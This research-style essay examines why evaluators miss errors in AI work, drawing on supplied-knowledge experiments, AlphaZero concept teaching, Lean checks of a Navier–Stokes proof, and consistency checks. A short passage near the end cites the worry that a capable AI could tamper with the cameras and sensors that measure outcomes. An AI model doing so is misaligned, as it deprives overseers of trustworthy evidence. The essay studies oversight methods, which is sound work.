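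On programming tasks, o4-mini, which OpenAI designed for longer reasoning, respected all the required facts in 77.0% of cases but also produced a working program in only 40.6%. Nearly half of its faithful attempts therefore failed for some other reason. Feng and colleagues attribute this to flawed reasoning, although the programs could also have failed because the model lacked a necessary fact that nobody had listed. The lists were good but imperfect, as two AI judges on average rated 94.3% of the facts as correct and 88.0% as necessary.

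Experimenters can't safely assume that reasoning aids never hurt performance. When Qwen-3 1.7B had the missing facts needed to answer the questions, turning on its longer thinking mode reduced its correct answers from 90.9% to 51.2%.

The number of supplied facts also matters. When Feng and colleagues added the missing facts from 499 other questions, Qwen-3 1.7B fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. An evaluator who receives only the relevant fact also gets a hint about where to look. Adding hundreds of other facts removes that hint, but the evaluator then has to find the relevant one.

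One remedy is to ask evaluators about the supplied fact after they give their verdict. Suppose that supplying a fact none of them knew raises detection from 20% to 50%, and that 60% of them absorbed it. If the fact helps only those who absorbed it, its effect on them is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 percentage points. This is a standard correction in causal inference for people who don't take the treatment they were offered. The correction fails if an evaluator forgets the fact but still remembers which part of the report it drew attention to.

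Models have particular trouble using supplied facts that contradict their training. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 yes-or-no questions about causes. In one example, they told the model that heavy rain causes a boy called Timmy to eat vegetables and asked whether rain improves his health. The models were right 60% to 75% of the time on questions with new information like this. When the supplied fact contradicted what they had learned, such as a claim that heavy rain makes deserts expand, accuracy fell to around 50%, no better than guessing.

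Inventing new names, as Gu and colleagues did, avoids most of these conflicts. If the design needs a conflict, it helps to record both the invented and the real answer as references. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), models see examples of an artificial rule, then a question they should answer using the real one. A response that matches the artificial rule shows the model learned it but applied it where it doesn't belong. An experimenter could use the same method to distinguish evaluators who never learned a supplied fact from those who learned it but misused it.

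### Facts made up and facts worked out

An evaluator could not work out where Derek Veylan was born, however long they thought about it. For made-up facts like this, a knowledge gap is never also a reasoning gap, although it can be for knowledge that an AI deduced. An experimenter who studied only made-up facts would find the two kinds of gap clearly separated, and might wrongly expect the same for an AI's discoveries.

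Yamin and colleagues also built an artificial world that contains both kinds of fact. They generated a random network of entities and trained small models on it from scratch. An atomic fact is a single link, such as from A to B, and a model can learn it only by seeing it. An inferred fact joins two links, such as from A to B and from B to C, so a model that knows both links can deduce it. They trained the models on every atomic fact and some of the inferred ones until the models could deduce inferred facts they had never seen. Giving an evaluator an inferred fact saves them a step of reasoning, but they could not have reached an atomic fact alone.

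Yamin and colleagues used this world to study how models respond when one link changes. Models that practised such changes only after their main training learned to repeat the altered link even when it was irrelevant to the question, whereas models that practised them during main training learned to handle them almost perfectly. An evaluator's ability to use a supplied fact can therefore depend on how they acquired their other knowledge.

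In hidden-rule tasks, the AI has to work out something the experimenter already knows. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) start with a hidden value z and generate training documents that each carry a little evidence about it. They then ask questions of a different form, which a model can answer reliably only if it has learned z. In one task, they trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and an unknown "City 50337", which was Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no document named Paris. Across five hidden cities, the trained models named the right one 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. They could also answer questions about the local food, although less reliably than someone who had been told the city.

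Both aids are available here. Suppose an AI's report says the official language of City 50337 is Portuguese, and an evaluator who has the distances misses the error. The experimenter can tell the evaluator that the city is Paris, or provide a globe and more time to locate it from the distances. Each distance places the city on a circle around a known one. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. If either aid helps the evaluator find the error, the experimenter has observed the coincidence directly.

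Other versions of the task cover different ways of gaining knowledge. In one, the model is told whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even. Enough of these sums determine every value by elimination, so the knowledge is deductive. In another, the model is given the results of coin flips. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence, and some doubt would remain even for an evaluator with the same flips and unlimited time.

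These experiments used models that are now old, and Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, particularly for more complex rules. GPT-3.5 also did worse with up to 200 of the documents in its prompt than when it trained on thousands of them, although it wasn't allowed to reason in writing in either case. Giving an evaluator some of the AI's data may therefore not put them in the AI's position. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this work with a finding by Betley and colleagues that models can describe behaviour they have been trained to display. In both cases, the model picks up a pattern without writing a derivation that an evaluator could read.

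Hidden-rule tasks can test whether the two causes coincide, but they can't reproduce a situation in which nobody can supply either aid, because the experimenter who set the task already knows the answer.

### A proposal: varying the number of steps behind a fact

An experimenter could test the coincidence more precisely by keeping the missing fact the same and varying the number of steps needed to derive it. The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

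In an invented guild, every member has a seal. In one version, the guild assigns seals arbitrarily and records them in a register. In the other, an apprentice's seal follows from the master's under published rules, which depend on where and when the apprentice qualified. An AI's report attributes a document with a falcon seal to a member called Orla, whose seal is actually a heron. The evaluator has the rules, the membership records and the founder's seal, but not the register. Both versions have the same error and the same missing fact, that Orla's seal is a heron. The only things that change are whether the evaluator can work out that fact by reasoning and how many generations separate Orla from the founder.

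Suppose that each generation takes 4 minutes to work through, that applying the result to the report takes another 5, and that evaluators normally have 10 minutes. If Orla is n generations from the founder, the evaluator needs 4n + 5 minutes. An evaluator who never slips and always uses a supplied fact would get these results:

| Generations | Minutes needed | No aid | Fact supplied | 30 extra minutes | 4n extra minutes |
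|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 4 | 21 | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 8 | 37 | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 12 | 53 | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Register only | No limit is enough | Missed | Caught | Missed | n/a |

If everyone gets 30 extra minutes, the two aids give different results again at 12 generations, but only because the time runs out. The extra time should grow with the number of generations. If the coincidence argument is right, evaluators given the fact and evaluators given the time will then catch the error about equally often when the seal follows from the rules. When only the register contains the seal, the two rates should still differ widely. Evaluators in that version could get the same range of extra times. The experimenter should give extra time rather than a worked breakdown, because the breakdown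 might already contain part of the derivation.

Equal rates would not be enough to confirm the argument. Suppose that nobody catches the error unaided and that each aid leads 60% of evaluators to catch it. Either aid might work for the same 60%, so that 60% would also catch it with both. But it's also possible that only the fact works for 40%, only the time works for another 40%, and either works for the remaining 20%, so that everyone would catch it with both. The interaction is 60 − 60 − 60 + 0 = −60 in the first case and 100 − 60 − 60 + 0 = −20 in the second. If adding an aid never makes an evaluator miss the error, the size of a negative interaction is the minimum share of evaluators for whom either aid alone is enough. The experiment therefore needs all four groups of the two-by-two design: neither aid, the fact only, the time only, and both.

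The clearest evidence against the argument would be a large gap between the effects of giving evaluators the fact and giving them extra time that persists in the rule-based version, where they have enough time and can do each step. Slips alone would probably cause some gap. If evaluators get each generation right 97% of the time, only about 69% (0.97^12) will get all 12 right. The experimenter can measure the slip rate on single generations and use it to predict the result for 12. The argument is in doubt if evaluators with extra time do much worse than predicted, or if the interaction is near zero, which would mean that the two aids mostly fix different misses. In either case, the coincidence would hold for an ideal evaluator but describe real ones poorly.

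If the evaluators who derived the seal instead caught more errors than those who were told it, the likely reason would be that some of those told it ignored or distrusted it, as many of Feng and colleagues' models seem to have done. Asking all the evaluators what Orla's seal is after they give their verdict would help to check this.

Establishing that two rates are equal takes a large sample. When both are near 60%, measuring the difference to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 740 evaluators per group at each depth. This would be expensive with people but feasible with models. New worlds are also cheap to build. Gu and colleagues spent $372 on the language-model calls that produced their two worlds and the questions.

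The guild is an easier test than most discoveries would be, because the evaluator always knows which step comes next. Someone looking for a lemma has many possible steps and usually can't tell which ones lead to it. The experimenter could imitate this by allowing three possible rules at each generation, with no sign of which is right until the end, which would create 3^12 = 531,441 routes through 12 generations. The supplied fact would be as short as before, but an evaluator given extra time instead of the fact would need enough for the whole search, which no human could finish.

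## Fields where a machine can check superhuman work

An experimenter who invents a world knows the answer because they made it up. In chess and formal mathematics, nobody needs to know the answer beforehand, because a program can judge work that surpasses any human's. A chess engine rates a move by searching possible replies, and a proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. But the program's verdict alone doesn't explain why an evaluator missed an error. The evaluator can find out that a move loses, or that a theorem holds, without learning anything that would help them judge the next one.

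### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's chess knowledge is spread across the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read it directly. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted some of it and tried to teach it to grandmasters. This is interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models.

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues kept only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves, because these positions were likely to involve ideas that the system learned late. For each position, they took the line of play that the search chose and several worse lines that it rejected.

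The network represents each position along these lines as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a set of weights that makes the weighted sum of these numbers higher along the favoured line than along the rejected ones, or lower if the plan works by avoiding something. Of the sets that met this condition, they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero, and treated it as a candidate concept.

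They tested the method on strategic themes that humans had already labelled. The weights correctly ordered 92% of test comparisons in the layer they later used for the grandmasters' concepts. Pushing the network's internal numbers in the direction of a theme also made AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the extracted direction can affect AlphaZero's choice of move.

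Schut and colleagues then applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a comparison, helped less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. They attribute the removals to how they chose the student, so the figure doesn't estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught.

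The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then measured how well the internal representations of each set could reconstruct a concept. They kept the concept only if the AlphaZero set reconstructed it better at every level of detail they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 1.7% of the original ones. Some humans may still know a concept that passes this test, because a player can understand an idea that rarely appears in recorded games.

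### Four grandmasters before and after

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the human test. Each player solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The results do not identify the players.

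| Grandmaster | Before | After | Likely number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages and the number of puzzles each player saw. Together, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, a gain of 21 percentage points. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle. If the puzzles were independent, the standard error of the combined gain would be about 9 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because puzzles on the same concept resemble each other and only four people took part.

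The study had no comparison group, so the gain could have other causes. Before the final test, each player had seen at least a dozen positions in which AlphaZero often preferred a move that breaks the usual principles of chess, so they may have learned to look for surprising moves in general. The final puzzles could also have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. They could have tested these explanations by having a second group of grandmasters study AlphaZero's continuations from random positions, as the student network did, and by giving half of each group the two sets of puzzles in reverse order.

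However, the scores may understate what the players learned. In the final test, any move other than AlphaZero's counted as wrong, even if it was equally good, and the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. AlphaZero's choice is also an imperfect answer key. An engine's judgment is exact only in endgames with few enough pieces for databases to list the result of perfect play, and Schut and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial changes to a position may mislead AlphaZero.

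Even so, this is a rare example of something close to a supplied-knowledge condition in which a machine worked out the knowledge. One puzzle shows what the players received. The grandmaster developed a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to another square, which provoked a pawn advance, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so a queen sacrifice works four moves later. At first, the grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans in the four puzzles on this concept, but found two out of four in the final test.

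AlphaZero's continuations contain reasoning as well as facts, since they show how each side should respond. Nobody stated the concept in words, so each player had to infer it from examples. But the final puzzles came without continuations, and a player who improved must have learned something more general than a finished calculation.

The study was not designed to separate the two gaps. Schut and colleagues distinguish new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge from knowledge that humans do not yet have, but call both "super-human knowledge". AlphaZero also derived everything from the rules of chess, which every grandmaster knows, so a player with unlimited time could in principle work out the same ideas.

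The filters limit how far the result generalizes to other discoveries. They selected concepts that a network could learn from examples and that a simple weighted sum could represent. The students were also unusually strong. The experiment therefore shows, at most, that some humans can learn some machine-derived knowledge. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about trading material for space but missed a related one in the final test. This suggests that a concept can pass both filters and still be hard for a person to learn.

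### What Lean checks and what it leaves to readers

Machine checking is stricter in mathematics than in chess. In Lean, a theorem and its proof are both written as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from its rules. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add an unproved assumption, so a careful check also confirms that the proof contains neither. Readers must still judge whether the formal statement means what the author intended and, if a paper accompanies the proof, whether the two make the same argument.

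A formal statement can contain errors that Lean does not detect. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, construct an example that amounts to defining n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. If zero counts as a natural number, no such n exists, because every natural number equals itself plus zero. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for an empty set. The code therefore sets n = 0 and r = 1/(n + 1) = 1, then proves that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Lean accepts this proof even though r is undefined in the original text.

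They also prove that no program can decide in every case whether definitions like this one make sense, even if it could solve the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no computer can solve in general. A reader can still settle a particular case, as the argument about adding zero shows.

The difficulty has also appeared in practice. In spring 2026, Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who examined one book for which Meta reported translating 56% of the target statements. He could not find a single translated statement without a fatal error. Other AI models had done most of the checks on whether the translations preserved the meaning.

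The second kind of mismatch arises even when the formal statement is right. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a faulty proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is actually 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). An AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it can repair an error on the way, and the written proof stays wrong.

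An attribution experiment that uses Lean's verdict as its answer key can therefore score evaluators wrongly. Suppose one evaluator approves the written proof of this claim and another rejects it because of the false factorisation. If the experimenter takes Lean's acceptance to mean that the written proof is correct, the experiment will count the first evaluator's missed error as a correct judgment and the second evaluator's correct rejection as a false alarm.

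### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, the gap between a paper and its code became a practical concern for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for solving it and allows four versions of the answer. Versions A and B claim that flows stay smooth, while C and D claim that they can break down.

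OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D on 8 September. In the solution, a smooth external force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The fluid's speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. OpenAI had started work a week before the announcement, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. The group of AI agents that found the proof had about 10,000 working at once, and reached it about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and verifying a version in Lean.

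Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole in the official wording, which permits an external force. Many mathematicians care more about whether a flow can break down without such a force, which the proof leaves open. Lean can check a proof of a formal version of the official statement, but it cannot determine whether that statement captures the question people wanted answered.

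Most mathematicians accepted the theorem anyway. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the code had compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree on its correctness, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*. He also said that the 166-page paper was "not written for humans" and had taught mathematicians little so far. James Maynard of the University of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper. An experimenter would therefore know whether the formal theorem had been proved, but would find few people who could explain the knowledge behind it.

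It is also unclear how much of that knowledge the AI derived independently. According to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems with AI tools and announced their own result about 12 hours before OpenAI. Their result concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

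Buckmaster and Alpöge built on a method of the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. If OpenAI's proof used the same method, specialists in that method could supply some of the knowledge that other readers lack. By October, however, several groups of experts thought the proof took a different approach, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese summary of Scientific American's reporting. The mathematician Gonzalo Cao-Labora suggested that OpenAI might have published the proof before understanding it.

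### Two places where paper and code differ

On 6 October, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his co-authors Bastounis and Circelli published their comparison of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code. Their first example is Lemma 8.6, which limits how rough the solution of an intermediate equation can be. The paper controls the first m derivatives of that solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the code needs m + 5, so the code proves a weaker result than the paper claims.

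Here the paper's stronger claim seems easy to justify by hand. The argument splits the input into waves of different frequencies. Controlling four extra derivatives makes the wave at frequency k shrink in proportion to 1/|k|⁴, and solving the equation can enlarge it by a factor proportional to |k|, which leaves 1/|k|³. The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, on which the sum of such terms is finite whenever the power is greater than 2, so four derivatives are enough. The code instead sums terms with a power of 4, which requires a fifth derivative.

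The second difference is larger and concerns a limit on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses near its end to prove that two solutions must be identical. In the paper, this limit depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities in a region. The Lean version also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place, and its proof uses a different argument. It holds at every moment in the relevant period, whereas the paper's version holds at almost every moment. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two limits hard to compare, so neither version simply includes the other.

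The researchers say that Lean's check of the code cannot establish whether the written proof is correct, and they take no position on that themselves. They checked only these two differences in detail but expect others. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking. GPT-6 Astra described the first difference in under four minutes, but the researchers had told it which lemma they suspected and that they feared a mistranslation. Its speed therefore doesn't show how long it would have needed to find the problem in 166 pages without a hint.

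OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy and said that its models might have produced two distinct proofs. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so the theorem is probably true. If OpenAI's explanation is right, a reader who finds a gap in the paper cannot assume that the code fills that gap using the paper's approach. The reader has to find the corresponding part of the code, if there is one, and translate its argument back into ordinary mathematics.

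OpenAI set up an independent mathematics advisory group on 21 September to help review and share new results, but the group has no say in how fast the company pursues them, according to NPR. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October gave readers far more text to compare with code. Peter Woit notes in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that when a committee released the Lean code for the later Yang–Mills proof but kept the written version secret, other groups began using AI agents within hours to write their own explanations. Such explanations could make the knowledge easier to learn, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone must also check whether a translation out of Lean is faithful.

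### Which conditions an experimenter could run

With a verdict available, an experimenter can start to fill the two-by-two design. Chess and formal proof allow different parts of it.

| Condition | Chess | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | Run, with players choosing moves | Possible for any formally checked claim |
| Knowledge only | Partly run, for concepts that passed both filters | Possible if someone can state a checked lemma in terms the evaluator understands |
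| Reasoning help only | Possible with more time, but not run | Possible with more time, or with Lean checking the evaluator's own steps |
| Both aids | Possible, but not run | Possible where both aids above are available |

Players in the AlphaZero study had to find moves, so the study didn't test whether they would miss errors in an AI's work. To test this, an experimenter could show grandmasters moves from a weaker AI, some of them mistakes, and ask which ones AlphaZero would reject. One group would study the relevant concept first, and another would get several extra hours per puzzle but no engine. Schut and colleagues gave players limited time and suggest that more time might have led to deeper insight, so extra time is a reasonable aid to test. If both groups caught the same errors, that would be evidence that the two causes coincide for at least some of AlphaZero's knowledge.

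Formal proof has one advantage over chess, which is that Lean can check a lemma that no human has derived. The evaluator then has good grounds to believe the lemma without trusting the AI or following the derivation, so the experimenter can supply the fact with very little of the reasoning. The evaluator must still understand what the lemma means, and the experimenter must supply the version that Lean checked. For example, the code does not establish the paper's version of Lemma 8.6.

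Lean can also help evaluators with reasoning alone. They can write out their own steps and find out immediately which ones are valid, without seeing any of the AI's proof. But the experimenter would have to restrict their use of Lean's library of existing theorems, because searching it could supply the missing fact.

These conditions are practical for a short lemma or a single puzzle. They are much harder to arrange for an error that depends on how all 166 pages of the paper fit together, because someone must first understand the argument well enough to decide which facts to give the evaluator. Giving the evaluator the whole paper would not be enough, since some mathematicians have read it and learned little. In chess, no grandmaster saw the concepts that the filters removed, so the knowledge-only condition has no data for them.

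### Why advice and policy have no such checker

Most work that people want from AI has no equivalent of a chess engine or a proof checker. The rules of chess determine the result of every position under perfect play, and the rules of logic determine whether a formal proof is valid, but no comparable rules determine whether a person should change careers or a government should tax sugar. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ground truth is much easier to validate in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

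Suppose an AI advises a city to replace its general bus fare subsidy with free passes for low earners. A program can check that the budget adds up, and perhaps that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. It can't check from the text whether people who qualify will apply for the passes, or whether higher fares will lead other passengers to drive instead. Even officials who agree on these effects may weigh traffic against poverty differently.

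A policy's results are only weak evidence of whether the advice behind it was good. The city can follow one policy at a time, so nobody observes what would have happened under the other. The results may also take years and depend on fuel prices or a recession, so they can be bad even when the advice was good, or the reverse. Results from many similar cities would help, but they show how well a kind of policy works on average, and an evaluator may have missed an error that matters in only one city.

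An AI grader can score such work quickly, but it is not a checker in the same sense. The grader of OpenAI's health conversations, for example, applied criteria that physicians had written. The physicians could not have included a danger they did not know about, so a grader that followed their criteria exactly would also miss an error involving that danger.

The experimenter faces almost the opposite difficulty here from the one with the Navier–Stokes proof. An official can often get a missing statistic from a specialist, or another month to think through the consequences, at least while the work depends on knowledge that humans have. But without a trusted verdict on the advice, the experimenter cannot tell whether an official who changes their mind after either kind of help has caught an error or made one.

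## Finding errors and bounding their causes without an answer key

An evaluator can sometimes establish that an AI's answer is wrong without knowing the right one. A specialist may rule the answer out, the AI may contradict it elsewhere, or later events may refute it. But learning that the answer was wrong doesn't show why an evaluator missed the error. They may have lacked a relevant fact, or known it and failed to reason from it.

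### Specialists who can rule out one option

A cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease may still be sure that it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments, called complementary labels, to estimate how often an AI is right. The method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options and a specialist for each. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's option is correct. A yes gives them the answer, while a no rules out one of the K − 1 wrong options, each with equal probability.

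Among the questions where the specialist said no, count a hit whenever the AI chose the option that the specialist rejected. A correct answer never produces a hit. A wrong answer produces one with probability 1/(K − 1), because the specialist was equally likely to reject any of the wrong options. The hit rate is therefore the AI's error rate divided by K − 1, which gives

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × hit rate.

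With four options and a hit rate of 0.10, the AI's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%.

If an evaluator had approved the AI's answers to 300 such questions, the estimate would imply about 90 missed errors. Only the 30 hits would be identifiable, and the other 60 errors would be somewhere among the remaining 270 answers.

A complementary label also gives less information than a right answer. With 300 complementary labels, the 70% estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 2.6 points for 300 right answers. Matching the 2.6 points would take nearly four times as many complementary labels.

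Yin and colleagues tried the method on exam questions with known answers, using small OpenAI models. The table gives average estimates from three runs, with the typical standard error of a single run in brackets. Each run used 300 complementary labels, or 120 for GPQA. The combined estimate adds the same number of right answers and uses K − 1 complementary labels for each.

| Test | Accuracy on the full test | Complementary labels only | Combined |
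|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 77.0% (8.0) | 78.0% (1.8) |
| MedQA | 92.7% | 92.7% (2.7) | 91.9% (1.1) |
| GPQA | 59.5% | 59.2% (9.4) | 65.1% (3.3) |
| MATH, multiple choice | 44.2% | 48.4% (7.7) | 44.9% (2.4) |

The averages are close to the full-test results in most cases, but a single run could be far off. The method performs worst when there are many options and the AI is often wrong. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, complementary labels alone gave an estimated accuracy of 10.8%, with a standard error of about 16 points. With 16 options, any observed hit rate above 1 in 15 makes the estimated accuracy negative.

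Yin and colleagues generated the labels in these tests from the answer keys instead of collecting them from real specialists. This guaranteed that every rejection was correct and that each wrong option was equally likely to be rejected. The results therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't show how reliable specialists would be.

### When the rejected option isn't random

Yin and colleagues warn that asking people for the most plausible wrong option would bias the estimate. Suppose the AI in the four-option example is still wrong 30% of the time, but it chooses the most tempting wrong option in 60% of its errors. If specialists always reject that option, the hit rate rises to 18% and the estimated accuracy falls to 46%. If they always reject an absurd option that accounts for only 10% of the AI's errors, the hit rate is 3% and the estimated accuracy is 91%. The AI's true accuracy is 70%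 in both cases. The paper's error bounds would not reveal this bias, because they cover only random sampling error.

Specialists can also reject the right answer, especially when it depends on knowledge an AI derived itself, because they may never have seen anything like it. Suppose an AI answers 98% of four-option questions correctly, and the specialist responsible for the right option wrongly rejects it 5% of the time. The estimated error rate would be about 7% instead of 2%. Most of the answers flagged as errors would be correct, and an experimenter would mistake them for missed errors.

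A hit identifies a specialist who might know what the original evaluator lacked. If the cardiologist can give a reason for rejecting the AI's diagnosis, an experimenter can pass that reason to new evaluators and see whether it is enough for them to catch the error. In the four-option example, two-thirds of the errors produce no hit, so the experimenter has no such specialist to ask.

The method also needs a list of options that includes the right one. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can be put into this form, for example by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether a bug comes from their part. This may fail for errors that lie between specialties. At Moonwell, the price feed correctly reported how much ether a cbETH token was worth, so an engineer responsible for the feed could truthfully have said it worked. The fault was in how the new configuration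 used the number.

### Contradictions between an AI's answers

Even without specialists, an evaluator can check whether an AI's answers are consistent with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* as a way to test models whose individual decisions no human can judge. They adapted it from metamorphic testing, in which programmers run software on related inputs and check that the outputs have the expected relationship.

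If an AI gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40% for the group stage, it has made a mistake, whatever happens in the tournament. But the mistake could be in either forecast, or in both. In general, this kind of check needs questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If the AI's answers don't fit that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

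A similar check would have caught the Moonwell error. Anyone who knew that cbETH trades above ether could have seen that the system's prices of $1.12 for cbETH and nearly $2,000 for ether could not both be right. The comparison alone would not have shown which price was wrong.

Fluri and colleagues ran their largest test on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). They looked for pairs of positions that should have the same rating but didn't.

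| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.25 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White and Black | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

When two ratings that should be equal differ by 0.5, at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more. A chess novice can use this to prove that a superhuman engine has made a large error. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, Leela put the chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

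These percentages are a minimum for Leela's errors, and they depend on how hard the researchers look. When Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm to search for contradictions, they found up to nine times as many as with random positions. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An engine that passed every check could still be wrong, because an AI that relies on the same false assumption everywhere will give consistent answers.

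Later work tries to remove contradictions as well as find them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes ArbitrageForecaster, a procedure that adjusts an AI's forecasts until they are consistent with one another. Such an adjustment can remove a contradiction without showing where the error was. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 60% chance that it won't. Adjusting both forecasts equally would move each to 50%. If the bill really had a 60% chance of passing, this would make the first forecast less accurate, even though it improved the second.

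An evaluator who approves two contradictory answers must have approved a wrong one, so the experimenter in an attribution study can record a miss. But the experimenter cannot run the supplied-knowledge condition from the contradiction alone, because the fact to supply depends on which answer is wrong. Telling the evaluator that the two chess positions are equivalent would only test whether they can see the contradiction, and they could see it without knowing how to rate either position.

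### Waiting for the outcome

Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching, suggested using hindsight to check models that outperform the best humans. People usually find it easier to recognise a good outcome than to work out how to produce it, especially after some time has passed. In her example, researchers could train one version of a stock-picking model on the judgments of analysts who have AI assistance, and another on records of which stocks rose over the following year. If the first version performs much worse, training on the analysts' judgments has not brought out the model's full ability.

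Cotra wanted researchers to use hindsight to test oversight methods, but thought it would be frightening to depend entirely on hindsight to train superhuman systems. A sufficiently capable AI could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure outcomes, so a result that looks good might not be real. She also thought that relying on outcomes postpones the harder problem of judging an AI's decisions before their consequences are known.

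Hindsight could still help find the causes of today's misses, provided experimenters keep the AI's work, the evaluator's verdict and reasons, every file the evaluator could open, and a record of the time spent on the review. Suppose an evaluator approves a faulty proof this year, and two years later mathematicians publish the lemma that exposes the fault. An experimenter could then repeat the review with the lemma, with extra time, with both, and with neither.

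This works better for AI evaluators than for human ones. The original human reviewer may have heard about the lemma by then and can't forget it, so the experimenter would have to recruit people who know roughly what the reviewer knew two years earlier. Such people become harder to find as the discovery spreads. A saved AI model can start each review from exactly the same state, so the experimenter can come close to observing all four potential outcomes for one evaluator and one error, which is impossible with a person. Each condition would need several repeats because a model's answers usually vary from run to run.

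To do this, experimenters have to save the model itself, not just its name, because companies change and withdraw models. Yin and colleagues give the same warning about their own tests, which they ran through OpenAI's online service.

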